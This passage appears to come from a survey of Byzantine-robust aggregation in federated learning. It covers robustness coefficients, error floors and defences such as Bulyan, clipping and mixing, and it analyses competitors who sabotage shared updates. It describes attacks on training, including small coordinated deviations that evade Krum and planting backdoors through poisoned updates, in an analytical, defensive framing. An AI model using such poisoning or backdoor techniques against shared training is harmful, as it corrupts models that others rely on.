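Multi-Krum's gain in speed over Krum is easier to establish. Averaging m updates reduces the error from noise in proportion to 1/√m, so without attackers Multi-Krum is about √(m/N) times as fast as plain averaging, according to the *Supplementary proofs*. With seven clients, Multi-Krum with m = 3 is about 65 per cent as fast as plain averaging, and Krum (m = 1) is about 38 per cent as fast. Bareilles and colleagues cite many papers whose experiments favour Multi-Krum, and some of these papers no longer test Krum.

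### Bulyan and the single-parameter attack

Krum and Multi-Krum score an update by its total distance from other updates, regardless of how that distance is divided among the parameters. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) showed how an attacker can exploit this.

Suppose a model has a million parameters and honest updates have independent noise of one standard deviation in each. Two honest updates are then about 1,414 standard deviations apart, because the small differences add up. The average of the honest updates is only about 1,000 from each of them. An attacker can therefore start from that average, shift one parameter by 1,000 standard deviations, and still be no further from the honest updates than they are from one another. In general, the shift an attacker can make in one parameter grows with √d, where d is the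 number of parameters. Colluders can make a larger shift, since identical updates lower one another's scores.

El Mhamdi and colleagues argue that guaranteeing training will reach a point where the gradient is zero is too weak, because a neural network's loss has many such points and an attacker with a lot of room to alter one parameter can lead training to a bad one.

Bulyan adds a coordinate-wise step to prevent this. The server first runs Krum repeatedly, removing the chosen update from the pool each time, until it has selected N − 2f updates. Then, for each parameter, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the N − 4f values closest to it. With eleven clients and two attackers, the server selects seven updates and averages three values per parameter. At most two of the seven updates are Byzantine, so a value 1,000 standard deviations from the rest can't get into the average.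 The server needs to compute pairwise distances only once, so Bulyan remains practical for large models.

Bulyan tolerates fewer attackers than Krum because it requires at least 4f + 3 clients. With seven clients, it can tolerate one Byzantine client instead of two, and with five banks, it can't tolerate any. Bulyan also averages fewer values than Multi-Krum with m = N − f, which lowers accuracy when every client is honest.

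Bulyan's coordinate-wise step does not relax the noise condition either. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) uses a version of Bulyan that selects N − 2f − 2 updates and gives it the same factor η as Krum. Like the coordinate-wise median, Bulyan is also vulnerable to small shifts in every parameter, which can add up to a large one.

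## The error that robust aggregation cannot remove

Every rule described so far lets some Byzantine influence through. The amount depends on the rule, the number of Byzantine clients and how much the honest updates differ from one another. The rules can be compared by their robustness coefficient, κ, which also limits how good a model the clients can be sure of getting, however long they train.

### The robustness coefficient

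Let F be a rule's output when N clients send updates, let S be a group of N − f of those clients, and let m̄ be the average of the group's updates. Then

κ = the largest possible value of ‖F − m̄‖² / V

where V is the average of ‖m_i − m̄‖² over the clients in S. The square root of V is the spread of the group's updates. The server doesn't know who is honest, so the maximum covers every possible set of updates and every group S that could be the honest one. With κ = 4, the output can be up to two spreads away from the honest average. With κ = 0.25, it is never more than half a spread away.

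Allouah, Gupta and colleagues introduced this measure in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), where κ could be any number large enough for the bound to hold. Bareilles and colleagues use the smallest such number, so each rule has a single coefficient.

No rule has a coefficient below f/(N − 2f). Suppose, for example, that five banks, one of them Byzantine, report a value for one parameter. Four send 0 and the fifth sends 1. If the four are the honest ones, V is zero, and any rule with a finite coefficient has to return 0. But the fifth bank could be honest and one of the four Byzantine. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so the rule returns 0 again. The honest values are now 0, 0, 0 and 1, with an average of 1/4 and a V of 3/16. The squared error is 1/16, and its ratio to V is 1/3, which equals f/(N − 2f).

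If four of twenty clients are Byzantine, the minimum is also 1/3. The bounds that Bareilles and colleagues proved for Krum and Multi-Krum are then as follows.

| Rule (N = 20, f = 4) | κ is at least | κ is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.33 | |
| Krum | 1.29 | 7.8 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging 16 updates | 1.33 | 4.4 |

The theorem for Multi-Krum has the inequality reversed, but its proof establishes an upper bound. The ranges for Krum and Multi-Krum overlap, so they do not show which rule is more robust in the worst case. Multi-Krum's upper bound is lower than Krum's only if the server averages at least ten of the twenty updates. Multi-Krum's bound is also loose. With no Byzantine clients and m = N, Multi-Krum is the plain average and its coefficient is 0, but the formula gives 1.

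Krum's lower bound comes from an example. Suppose that sixteen of twenty hospitals are honest, and that nine of them report 1 and seven report 0 because their patients differ. The honest average is 0.56. The four Byzantine hospitals also send 0, which makes eleven zeros and nine ones, so Krum returns 0. Its error of 0.56 is larger than the honest spread of 0.50. Krum can't do well here because it returns one of the submitted values, and none of them is close to the honest average. The median also returns 0. The trimmed mean discards four zeros and four ones, averages the remaining seven zeros and five ones, and returns 0.42, an error of 0.15.

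The trimmed mean's advantage is general. Allouah and colleagues show that its coefficient shrinks in proportion to f/N when few clients are Byzantine, as the universal minimum does. The coefficients of Krum, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median do not shrink this way. For example, if 500 honest clients send 0 and another 500 send 1, a single Byzantine client can make the median either 0 or 1, and both are one standard deviation from the honest average of 0.5. Bareilles and colleagues leave the exact coefficients of the trimmed mean and the two medians as an open problem.

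### From the coefficient to an error floor

Later rounds cannot be relied on to correct an error from an earlier one, because Byzantine clients can bias the aggregate in every round. Near a minimum, the honest gradients become too small to offset that bias.

Allouah and colleagues worked out what remains. In their theorem, each honest client computes its gradient on its whole dataset, so the updates contain no random noise. After T rounds with a suitable step size, the server can pick out a model whose gradient g, averaged over the honest clients, satisfies

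‖g‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4LΔ/T

Here G² measures heterogeneity. At every possible model, V, the average squared distance between the honest clients' gradients and their mean, is at most G². L limits how quickly the gradient changes with the parameters, and Δ is the initial loss minus the lowest possible loss.

The second term vanishes as T grows, but the first remains as the error floor. With twenty clients and four attackers, the upper bound of 7.8 on Krum's coefficient guarantees only that the gradient ends up shorter than about 5.6·G. Even a rule with the minimum coefficient would guarantee only 1.15·G. If clients' data differ so much that the gradient is already shorter than a rule's guaranteed bound at the start, the theorem does not guarantee any progress with that rule.

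A better algorithm could reduce this error but not eliminate it. Allouah and colleagues cite an earlier result that, for every algorithm, there are honest datasets on which the squared gradient remains of order (f/N)·G². The trimmed mean achieves this order when f is clearly below half of N.

In practice, clients usually compute gradients on random batches of data, which adds noise. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) constructs a case in which this noise creates a separate error floor of order σ²/(1 − κB²), where σ² is the noise variance and B limits how much clients' gradients differ relative to the length of their average. This floor grows without limit as κB² approaches one. The aggregation rule in this case is artificial, chosen to do as much harm as its coefficient κ allows, so a real rule with the same κ may do better.

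### Why more clients do not solve the problem

If all clients have the same kind of data, G is zero, and one might hope to drown out the remaining noise by recruiting more clients. Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that this works only up to a point. To bring the loss within ε of its minimum, each client needs a number of samples k of at least the order of

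1/(N·ε²) + (f/N)²/ε²

The first term is the ordinary error from learning on noisy data, and it falls as clients join. The second depends only on the Byzantine share, f/N. If 5 per cent of clients are Byzantine, the two terms are equal at 400 clients, ignoring constants. Adding any number of clients beyond 400 would reduce the samples each client needs by at most half.

The proof uses a model with one parameter and two possible situations. In one, the loss slopes slightly upwards, so the best parameter value is at the left end of the allowed range. In the other, it slopes slightly downwards, so the best value is at the right end. Honest clients report noisy measurements of the slope. Byzantine clients choose their reports so that the whole collection looks the same in both situations, and the server must therefore pick the wrong end fairly often in at least one of them. The server can avoid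 this error only if each client has so many samples that the honest reports differ between the two situations by more than a share f/N of false reports can hide.

Equivalently, with k samples per client, the error is at least of order (f/N)/√k. Yin and colleagues found the same Byzantine term for the trimmed mean. A phone that produces new data every day can keep reducing this error, but a hospital with a fixed archive of scans cannot reduce it below the bound set by its k.

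Zhu and colleagues proved a higher limit under the weaker assumption that gradients have bounded variance but may include rare extreme values. The Byzantine term is then at least of order √(f/N)/√k, because attackers can imitate the extreme values that honest clients occasionally send. With 5 per cent of clients Byzantine, this is more than four times the previous limit.

Alistarh and colleagues also found an algorithm that nearly reaches their limit for convex losses. The server keeps a running average of each client's gradients and permanently removes any client whose average strays further from the rest than noise could explain. The allowed deviation shrinks over the rounds, so an attacker who pushes steadily in one direction must push very gently or eventually be caught. A second test checks the gradients against the direction in which the model has moved. The method assumes that all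 honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. A children's hospital among geriatric clinics would differ from the rest in every round, and the server would probably remove it.

### Deviations inside the honest spread

The lower bounds imply that some undetectable attack exists. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that such attacks also work on real networks. Its attack makes small, coordinated changes to many parameters, whereas earlier defences had assumed that an attacker must change some parameters by a lot.

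Distance tests miss these changes because honest updates in a large model are themselves far from their average, which also made the single-parameter attack on Krum possible. A false update that deviates by less than the usual noise in each parameter is closer to the honest average than most honest updates are. A distance threshold strict enough to reject it would also reject most honest updates, and Krum may even select it over them.

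Small deviations do more damage than noise of the same size from honest participants because they all point in the same direction and so accumulate from round to round.

With a fifth of the clients corrupt, the attack reduced a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, by 50 per cent. The trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan all failed to stop it. The attackers did not need to see the honest updates, since they could estimate from their own data how much honest updates vary. In other experiments they planted backdoors, which make the model give a chosen wrong answer to particular inputs, without reducing its ordinary accuracy. Baruch and colleagues consider backdoors the more serious threat. A server that tests its model will notice a collapse in accuracy and can exclude clients until the model recovers, but it gets no warning of a backdoor from these tests.

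### Heterogeneity

Differences between clients' data widen the honest spread and so leave more room for false updates. Unlike sampling noise, they do not shrink as each client collects more data. (They can also give a client its own reason to misreport.)

Allouah and colleagues measured the effect on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They divided the images very unevenly among the honest clients, so each had mostly a few of the ten digits. Four of the seventeen clients were Byzantine and tried five attacks, including an optimised version of Baruch and colleagues' attack. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.0 per cent accuracy. The table gives each rule's accuracy under the attack that lowered it most, with and without two repairs described below.

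| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Krum alone learned nothing, since guessing would score about 10 per cent. The geometric median did far better than the trimmed mean, although the trimmed mean has the better κ. This coefficient describes the worst possible set of updates, so it is a poor guide to how rules rank on a particular dataset. The figures also somewhat overstate performance, because they record the highest test accuracy reached at any point in 800 steps.

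### Momentum and clipping

With momentum, each client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

new average = β · old average + (1 − β) · new gradient

If the true gradient changes slowly, setting β = 0.9 shrinks independent noise to less than a quarter of its original size. Honest updates become more alike, which makes malicious ones harder to disguise. In the analysis by Allouah and colleagues, the error from noise, averaged over the random batches, then vanishes as training continues, leaving only a floor proportional to κG².

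Momentum does not reduce G, because a difference in data is the same in every round and averaging over time does not remove it. All the clients in the MNIST experiment used momentum, and Krum still failed. Momentum also requires clients to return round after round, as banks do but most phones do not.

*Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes centred clipping, in which the server keeps a reference vector based on the momentum from earlier rounds. The server leaves an update alone if it lies within a distance ρ of the reference, pulls it back to that distance if it lies further away, and then averages all N updates. No client can move the result by more than ρ/N from the reference.

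For the five clients from the first example, with a reference of (1, 2) and ρ = 1, the four honest updates are close enough to the reference to pass unchanged. The server changes the false update from (−9, −18) to (0.55, 1.11), so the average is (0.91, 1.82) instead of (−1, −2).

The server doesn't need to know f to clip updates, and Yue and colleagues cite earlier tests in which the method was stable for values of ρ from 0.1 to 1,000. But clipping has no effect on deviations smaller than ρ. It also pulls in updates from honest clients with unusual data, and if attackers gradually shift the reference, the server clips towards the wrong point.

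### Bucketing and mixing

Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing make the updates more alike before the server applies a robust rule. In bucketing, the server shuffles the updates into random groups, averages each group and applies the rule to the averages. Groups of two roughly halve the variance among honest updates, but one Byzantine client contaminates its whole group. With twenty clients, four of them Byzantine, groups of two produce ten averages, of which up to four are contaminated. Groups of four produce only five averages, and up to four of those may be contaminated, which would leave no honest majority.

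Bucketing also depends on chance, because a shuffle can group similar clients together and leave the differences between groups as large as before. Allouah and colleagues attribute bucketing's poor worst-case results to this randomness, and in their table bucketing even made the geometric median perform worse.

In their own method, nearest-neighbour mixing, the server replaces each update with the average of the N − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies the robust rule. This involves no shuffling. In the twenty-hospital example, each 1 becomes the average of nine ones and seven zeros, which is 0.56, and each 0 becomes the average of eleven zeros and five ones, which is 0.31. Krum now returns 0.31 instead of 0, and its error falls from 0.56 to 0.25.

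If the rule has coefficient κ on its own, its coefficient after mixing is at most

8f/(N − f) · (κ + 1)

With one Byzantine client in a hundred, mixing lowers the upper bound for Krum from 5.9 to 0.56. The improvement disappears once ten are Byzantine. With four Byzantine clients in twenty, the formula gives 2(κ + 1), which is worse than the bound without mixing. Mixing raised worst-case accuracy in every comparison in the MNIST experiment, where nearly a quarter of the clients were Byzantine, but the theorem does not explain why.

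Mixing did not help against every attack. Under the attack with small deviations, the geometric median reached 92.0 per cent alone and 81.3 per cent with mixing. Mixing also requires the server to know f and compare all pairs of updates, which takes about as long as Krum. Every algorithm's error has a lower bound of order (f/N)·G², so mixing can reduce a poor rule's error to that order but no further.

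### Newer defences

Work since then has mostly tried to improve results on heterogeneous data. Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025) say in *PRODIGY* that models still fail to converge under the best current attacks when clients' data differ, even with the earlier repairs. Their rule multiplies two scores for each client. The first is higher when the client's update is close to others, but it ignores the f − 1 nearest neighbours so that colluders gain nothing by sending identical vectors. The second is higher when the update's nearest neighbours vary more, on the grounds that honest clients rarely send nearly identical updates. The server drops the f clients with the lowest products and takes a weighted average of the rest.

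Ergisi and colleagues ran experiments with 10 to 100 clients, 10 to 30 per cent of them Byzantine, and report better worst-case accuracy than with established rules. The evidence is experimental, and attackers who know the scores could presumably make their updates more varied.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) addresses a side effect of filtering. Once the server has removed suspicious clients, the remaining ones may hold few examples of some classes, and weighting them equally then makes the model worse at those classes. In the paper's method, the server learns the clients' weights together with the model, with a cap on each weight and a limit on how many clients can have a nonzero weight. Each training step takes two rounds of communication. The paper reports higher accuracy than existing methods on very uneven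 data, but its theorem still guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum when some clients are attackers.

Yue and colleagues let the server switch between several existing defences, because no single one did well against every attack. They then designed an attack that lowered accuracy by 8 to 10 per cent more than earlier attacks, and concluded that existing defences "should not be regarded as secure".

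### When plain averaging does better

All of these limits assume that Byzantine clients can send any vector. A client that computes its update correctly from wrongly labelled data is a weaker opponent, whether the mislabelling is malicious or careless. Its update is still the gradient of a real loss, and in simple classifiers such gradients have bounded length.

*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that plain averaging has an error of the best possible order under label poisoning if the clients' data are heterogeneous enough. In its experiments, leading robust rules did not always outperform averaging.

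A rough calculation shows that plain averaging can have a better error guarantee than any robust rule. If the mislabelled updates lie on average a distance A from the honest average, they shift the plain average by (f/N)·A. With four attackers among twenty clients, this shift is 0.2·A, while no robust rule can guarantee an error below √(1/3), or about 0.58, times the honest spread. Averaging therefore has the better guarantee when A is less than about 2.9 times the spread. Mislabelled updates meet this condition more easily when the honest clients differ more.

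The twenty-hospital example illustrates this, since the four false zeros are no more extreme than the honest zeros. The plain average of all twenty values is 0.45, 0.11 from the honest average. The trimmed mean is off by 0.15, Krum with mixing by 0.25, and Krum and the median by 0.56 each.

In Yin and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the median clearly beat the average against mislabelled digits. They had divided the images at random, so honest clients had similar data and the mislabelled updates stood out. When Allouah and colleagues tried a mislabelling attack on their uneven division, the coordinate-wise median reached only 33.3 per cent accuracy and the trimmed mean 36.9. With mixing, both exceeded 93 per cent. Allouah and colleagues did not test the plain average under attack, but the large improvement suggests that the two rules had lost much of their accuracy by ignoring honest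 clients with unusual data.

*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) likewise finds that Byzantine clients harm a model's performance on new examples more than poisoned data does. In its numerical example, Byzantine clients react to a change in a single honest sample and amplify it round after round by sending values just moderate enough for the aggregation rule to accept. Clients that can only corrupt their data before training starts can't adapt like this.

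A worst-case defence can thus reduce accuracy more than the attack it is meant to stop. But a server that uses plain averaging relies on clients doing nothing worse than mislabelling data, which it can't check from the updates. If even one client sends an arbitrary vector, that client controls the model.

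## Why a competitor gains from spoiling its updates

Unlike a Byzantine client, a competitor has a definite goal, so its behaviour is easier to predict. Dorner and colleagues worked out what competitors would do under plain averaging, starting with the simplest learning task, estimating an average in a single round.

Suppose ten insurers plan to sell a new kind of policy and each wants to know μ, the average cost of a claim. Insurer i has k past claims, and their mean is its honest update g_i. It sends the server a message m_i, the server returns the average of the ten messages, and each insurer then chooses its own final estimate. This is a special case of FedSGD, because when the loss is the squared distance to the data, one step of size ½ from zero gives the average of the data.

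### The reward, the attack and the defence

An insurer with a better estimate than its rivals can set better prices. The game therefore gives client i the reward

(average squared error of the other clients) − λ · (squared error of client i)

The number λ is positive and may differ between clients. A client with λ = 5 would accept a small increase in its own error only if its rivals' average error rose by more than five times as much.

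Before sending its update, a client may distort it:

m_i = g_i + a_i·ξ_i + b_i

Here ξ_i is random noise with a mean of zero and an average squared length of one, so a_i sets the noise level. The term b_i is a bias, meaning a shift that the client chooses deliberately. An honest client sets both to zero. (Moderate noise makes an update less accurate in the same way as leaving out some of the data would.)

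When the average comes back, each client can protect itself against the others by giving extra weight to its own data. Its final estimate is

(1 − β) · (the server's average, corrected for the client's own distortion) + β · g_i

With β = 0 the client trusts the other clients fully, and with β = 1 it ignores them.

### Why sabotage is free

The correction in the defence formula lets client i spoil its update without harming its own model. The client subtracts (m_i − g_i)/N from the average it receives, where m_i is the update it sent, g_i is its true update and N is the number of clients. This removes its own distortion, which its rivals can't do.

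Suppose insurer A's claims average 100.4 and the nine other updates, all honest, add up to 899.6. The honest average is then 100.0. A tosses a coin to decide whether to add 5 to its update or subtract 5. The result is to add, so A sends 105.4, and the server returns 100.5 to everyone. A subtracts 5/10 and recovers 100.0. The other nine are left with 100.5 and don't know whether the coin toss raised or lowered their estimate.

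A participant can also gain from sending false information and ignoring it afterwards even if it has no rivals. *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023) describes participants who want to avoid the cost of collecting data. They submit a large invented dataset, receive everyone else's real data in return, and leave the invented data out of their own analysis. Unlike a competitor, they gain nothing from the harm this does to others.

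### What each client's error consists of

Let e be the average squared error of a client that uses only its own data. If all clients draw their samples from the same distribution with variance σ², then e = σ²/k. Dorner and colleagues show that the average squared error of client i in the game is

(1 − β)² · (e/N + D) + β² · e + 2β(1 − β) · e/N

where D is the damage done by the other clients:

D = (sum of the others' a_j² + squared length of the sum of the others' b_j) / N²

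The term e/N is the error of an honest average over all N clients. D is divided by N² because each message has a weight of 1/N in the average and the error is squared. The term β²·e comes from the client's own data. Those data also make up 1/N of the server's average, so the two estimates that the client combines share some error, which the last term accounts for. The formula omits client i's own noise and bias because the client has subtracted them.

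The damage from independent noise always adds up across clients, but biases can reinforce or cancel each other. If two of ten clients each add independent noise of level 5, they do damage of 0.5 to the rest. If they each shift their updates by 5 instead, the damage is 1 when they shift in the same direction and zero when they shift in opposite directions.

The formula still applies when clients' data differ, provided they all want to know the overall average. In that case, e also includes the variance between the clients' true means.

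In units where e = 1, an insurer on its own has an error of 1, and ten honest insurers that trust one another each have an error of 0.1. If A adds noise of level 5, each rival's error rises by 25/100 = 0.25 to 0.35, while A's own error stays at 0.1. A's reward therefore rises from 0.1 − 0.1λ to 0.35 − 0.1λ, a gain of 0.25 whatever the value of λ.

### Why no amount of noise is enough

The rivals can respond by relying more on their own data. The error is smallest when

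β = D / (e − e/N + D)

The table shows how much this helps the nine rivals when only A adds noise.

| A's noise level | Rivals' error with β = 0 | Best β | Rivals' error with best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 25.10 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

As long as the damage D is finite, the best β is below 1, because even a very noisy average contains some information. Rivals therefore still give the average some weight, and A can always hurt them further by adding more noise. A gains by going from 50 to 51, or from 500 to 501, and so does every other insurer. Dorner and colleagues conclude that the game has no Nash equilibrium in which all distortions are finite, even if clients choose their noise levels at random. If something capped the noise, there would be an equilibrium in which every client added as much as the cap allowed.

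If only A added unlimited noise, its rivals would give up on the server's average, leaving A with an error of 0.1 and the others with an error of 1. But A would still rely on the other nine insurers' updates, and each of them would gain by adding noise to its own. Once a second insurer also adds unlimited noise, every insurer faces at least one rival whose noise it can't remove. None can do better than use its own data, so all ten are back at an error of 1. Finite noise has nearly the same effect, since errors already reach 0.996 if all ten add noise of level 50 and each chooses its best β.

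The analysis shows that at every finite level of distortion, each client has an incentive to distort its updates more, and that the benefit of collaborating disappears as distortion grows. Because the game has no equilibrium, it doesn't strictly predict how much the clients will end up distorting.

A client in this game can defend itself only by choosing a weighted average of two numbers. A cleverer defence might sometimes do better. For example, if A's rivals knew that it always adds or subtracts exactly 1,000, they could easily tell from their own data which it had done and correct for it. A would avoid this by drawing its noise from a normal distribution. Dorner and colleagues did not look for the best possible defence, partly because finding the best way to estimate a mean with three or more components is difficult even for a single client.

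### What a large λ changes

In this game, even a firm that cares mostly about its own model adds noise to its updates, because the noise does not affect its own error. A firm with λ = 1,000 gains the same 0.25 from noise of level 5 as a firm with λ = 0.1.

The value of λ determines how much the firms lose without a working collaboration. If all ten are honest, each has a reward of 0.1 − 0.1λ. If each uses only its own data, the reward is 1 − λ. With λ = 5 these are −0.4 and −4, so all ten would be much better off if all were honest, yet each still has a reason to cheat. With λ below 1, the firms prefer that nobody has a good model, so they have no reason to collaborate.

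A large λ does deter sabotage if sabotage also harms the saboteur's own model. Suppose a firm can remove only 90 per cent of its own noise from the average. Noise that raises its rivals' squared error by 0.25 then raises its own by a hundredth of that, 0.0025, and the firm gains from sabotage only if λ is below 100. If it can't remove any of its noise, it gains only if λ is below 1.

A standard model of a market gives an idea of how large λ might be. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, consider firms, such as the taxi companies in a city, that use machine learning to cut their costs. Each firm decides how much to produce, and prices depend on the total. Let s measure how similar the firms' products are, from 0 for unrelated products to almost 1 for nearly identical ones. If costs rise in proportion to the error of a firm's model, their formula for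 profits implies that, for small changes,

λ = (2 + (N − 2)·s) / ((N − 1)·s)

For ten firms, λ is about 1.1 if their products are nearly identical and about 3.1 if s is 0.1. It is always greater than 1, so these firms would all gain from honest collaboration. But λ is far below 100 unless the firms hardly compete, so a saboteur could benefit even if it removes its own noise imperfectly.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

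The result depends most on the assumptions that a client can completely remove its own distortion and that nobody punishes it for distorting. It depends less on the exact form of the reward and the ban on guessing the true mean.

In the market of Tsoy and Konstantinov, for example, profit is the square of a quantity that rises with rivals' costs, not a linear function of their errors. Each further increase in those costs is therefore worth more than the last, as long as every firm stays in business. By contrast, *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) uses a model in which the gain is limited, because a firm's share of customers can't exceed 100 per cent however bad the other models become. A firm's profit is that share multiplied by its precision, the chance that a customer who visits will buy. If ten firms each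 have a precision of 0.9 and a tenth of the customers, and the precision of nine of them falls to 0.8, then in the simplest version of the model the tenth firm's share rises to 11.1 per cent and its profit rises by a ninth.

A competitor gains from its rivals' errors in both markets, so it would benefit from sabotage in both if sabotage cost nothing. It would not benefit if the firms' products were complements, like printers and ink, because each firm then gains when the other's costs are low. The no-equilibrium result is fragile, however, because beyond a certain point more noise gains a firm almost nothing. If distortion had even a small cost that grew with its size, firms would stop at some finite level, though that level could still be high enough to ruin most of the collaboration.

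The ban on guesses is a technical condition that requires the bias b_i to be uncorrelated with g_i − μ, the sampling error in the client's own update. Without it, the analysis would have to cover strategies that work only by luck. Chen and colleagues point out that if the true mean is some particular number, the best strategy is to collect no data and report that number, but only a client that already knew the mean could follow it. Real insurers do know something in advance, for instance from similar policies. This would make them less dependent on each other, but they could still add noise, which would hurt any rival that used the average.

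### More than one round

Training a real model takes many rounds, and a client can't fully undo noise it added in an early one. The noise changes the model the server broadcasts, so in the next round every client computes its gradient at a different point. To recover a clean model, the client that added the noise would have to know which gradients its rivals would have sent without it. In their analysis of many rounds, Dorner and colleagues therefore let a client correct only for the noise it adds in the last round.

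Sabotage in earlier rounds therefore harms the saboteur too, and λ starts to affect its choice. Noise of a fixed size also does less lasting damage over many rounds. If the loss is strongly convex and the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the noise averages out much as sampling noise does, so it slows learning without stopping it. In the last round, however, the saboteur can again remove its own noise exactly, so it has the same incentive to sabotage as in the one-round game.

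It is less clear whether a saboteur can keep a good neural network for itself. Dorner and colleagues trained one to recognise handwritten characters, with each writer as a client. When a third of the writers added noise of level 9, the final loss rose by 0.042. But the reward was the loss of the shared model, minus any penalties, so the experiment confirms that noise does damage without testing whether the saboteurs could have escaped it. Sabotage over many rounds usually harms the saboteur's own model too, although *FedThief* (Zhang and Ye, 2025) reports experiments in which attackers ended up with clearly better models than the shared one.

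### Reputation and contracts

The ten insurers in the game interact only once, so they face no later consequences. Hospitals and banks often work together for years, and the prospect of future rounds can give selfish partners a reason to cooperate. Zhang, Ma and Chen (2021), in *Enabling Long-Term Cooperation in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, study clients that would like to save computing costs by training on little or none of their data. If the collaboration has no fixed end and the others punish anyone who contributes too little, many of these clients contribute. In their simulations, this reduced the number of free riders by up to 99.3 per cent.

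Punishment works in this model because Zhang and colleagues assume that clients report their local models truthfully and that the server can verify each client's contribution. Noise added by a competitor is harder to detect, because the other clients see only the average. A server that looked at individual updates would notice noise of level 5, since honest insurers are typically off by about 1. It would have much more trouble detecting noise of level 1, which looks like ordinary sampling error. But noise of level 1 from a single insurer raises its rivals' error only from 0.10 to 0.11. Reputation may therefore prevent the worst sabotage even if it can't prevent all of it.

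A contract could replace the threat of future punishment with immediate punishment, and the cross-silo projects in Kuo and colleagues' interviews all had contracts. But contracts face the same problem of proof, and those between rivals may also raise legal problems. Goltsman and Pavlov (2014), in *Communication in Cournot oligopoly*, note the concern that contracts punishing firms for false reports about their costs may violate antitrust law. A contract about model updates would not necessarily raise the same concern, since the updates needn't reveal prices or costs.

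Goltsman and Pavlov's results suggest that rivals can expect to learn little from each other if nobody can check or punish what they say. In their model, two firms tell each other their production costs and then decide how much to produce. In one example, both would earn more if they could commit to telling the truth. But a firm with high costs does better by claiming they are low, because its rival will then produce less. Under certain conditions, such as independent costs, the messages carry no information at all, and adding any fixed number of more rounds of talk doesn't help.

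The outcome can change if the firms report to a neutral mediator. In the example, the mediator makes an announcement only if both firms report high costs. A high-cost firm that lies may still scare its rival into producing less, but it no longer finds out what the rival will do. If low-cost rivals are common enough, the firm gains more from this information than from lying. Like the mediator, the server in federated learning receives every client's message and decides what each client gets back. Plain averaging doesn't use this control, since it returns the same vector to honest clients and saboteurs.

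## How robust rules perform against competitors

Robust rules may seem to deal with competitors already, because a Byzantine client can send any vector for any reason. A firm that adds noise to its update to hurt its rivals is a mild case of a Byzantine client. A rule that withstands the worst that f clients can do must also withstand f clients that pursue their own interests.

This argument is correct as long as the competitors are a minority. Suppose nine insurers pool their estimates of an average claim and one wants to mislead the rest. With plain averaging, that insurer could raise the others' error without limit. If the server returns the median instead, the result stays between honest estimates whatever the ninth insurer sends, and nobody has to know which insurer is dishonest or what it wants.

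However, the guarantee only limits how far the shared result can be from the truth when most clients are honest. It does not ensure that honesty is a client's best strategy, and clients can often do better by being dishonest when the rule is the median.

### Sabotaging a median

Suppose the nine insurers' sampling errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, so an insurer that uses only its own data has a squared error of 1. Eight insurers are honest. The ninth tosses a coin to decide whether to report an enormous positive or negative number. As in the earlier nine-client example, this moves the median by 0.15 on average. Its rivals don't know in which direction, and their squared error rises from 0.166 to 0.210 if they use the median without adjusting it.

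The ninth insurer does know the direction, so it corrects the median by 0.15 to get an unbiased estimate based on the other eight insurers' data. It then combines this with its own true estimate. Its squared error is about 0.16, much the same as if it had been honest. Sabotage therefore barely affects the insurer's own accuracy under the median, as under averaging. But under the median the gain from sabotage is small, and it is capped because submitting an even larger number would have the same effect.

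The median is strategyproof in one dimension, but this doesn't help here because the ninth insurer only wants its rivals to be wrong, in either direction.

Honesty is not a Nash equilibrium, since each of the nine insurers would gain by submitting an enormous number if the others were honest. If all nine do this, at least five of the numbers have the same sign, so the median is enormous too. The insurers then have to ignore it and rely on their own data, with an error of 1.

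### Where the Byzantine assumptions fail

The example departs from the Byzantine model in several ways.

| | Byzantine clients | Competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Number | At most f, fewer than half of N | Possibly all N |
| What determines the number | An assumption made in advance | Whether misreporting pays |
| Aim | None assumed | A good model for themselves and bad ones for rivals |
| Their own model | Irrelevant | Often better than the shared one |
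| Coordination | Complete | Anything from none to a coalition |
| Effect of a fine | None | Deterrence, if it exceeds the gain |

How well a robust rule performs against competitors depends most on f, the number of dishonest clients. The Byzantine model treats f as fixed by the environment, like the number of machines that will break down, but among competitors it depends on the aggregation rule, because the rule determines what a client gains by misreporting. Similar firms face similar incentives, so if one benefits from misreporting, all of them probably do, and f jumps from zero to N, the total number of clients. The server operator cannot solve this by assuming a larger f, because no rule is robust once half the clients are dishonest.

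If no client is honest, the robustness coefficient provides no guarantee, because it measures the distance to an average of honest updates, and there are none. A robust rule may then do worse than plain averaging. Suppose ten insurers all add normally distributed noise with standard deviation 5 to their estimates. The average of the ten has a mean squared error of 2.6, and the median has one of 3.6. The median is less accurate because it discards some of the information in the updates, which has no benefit when all the updates are equally bad.

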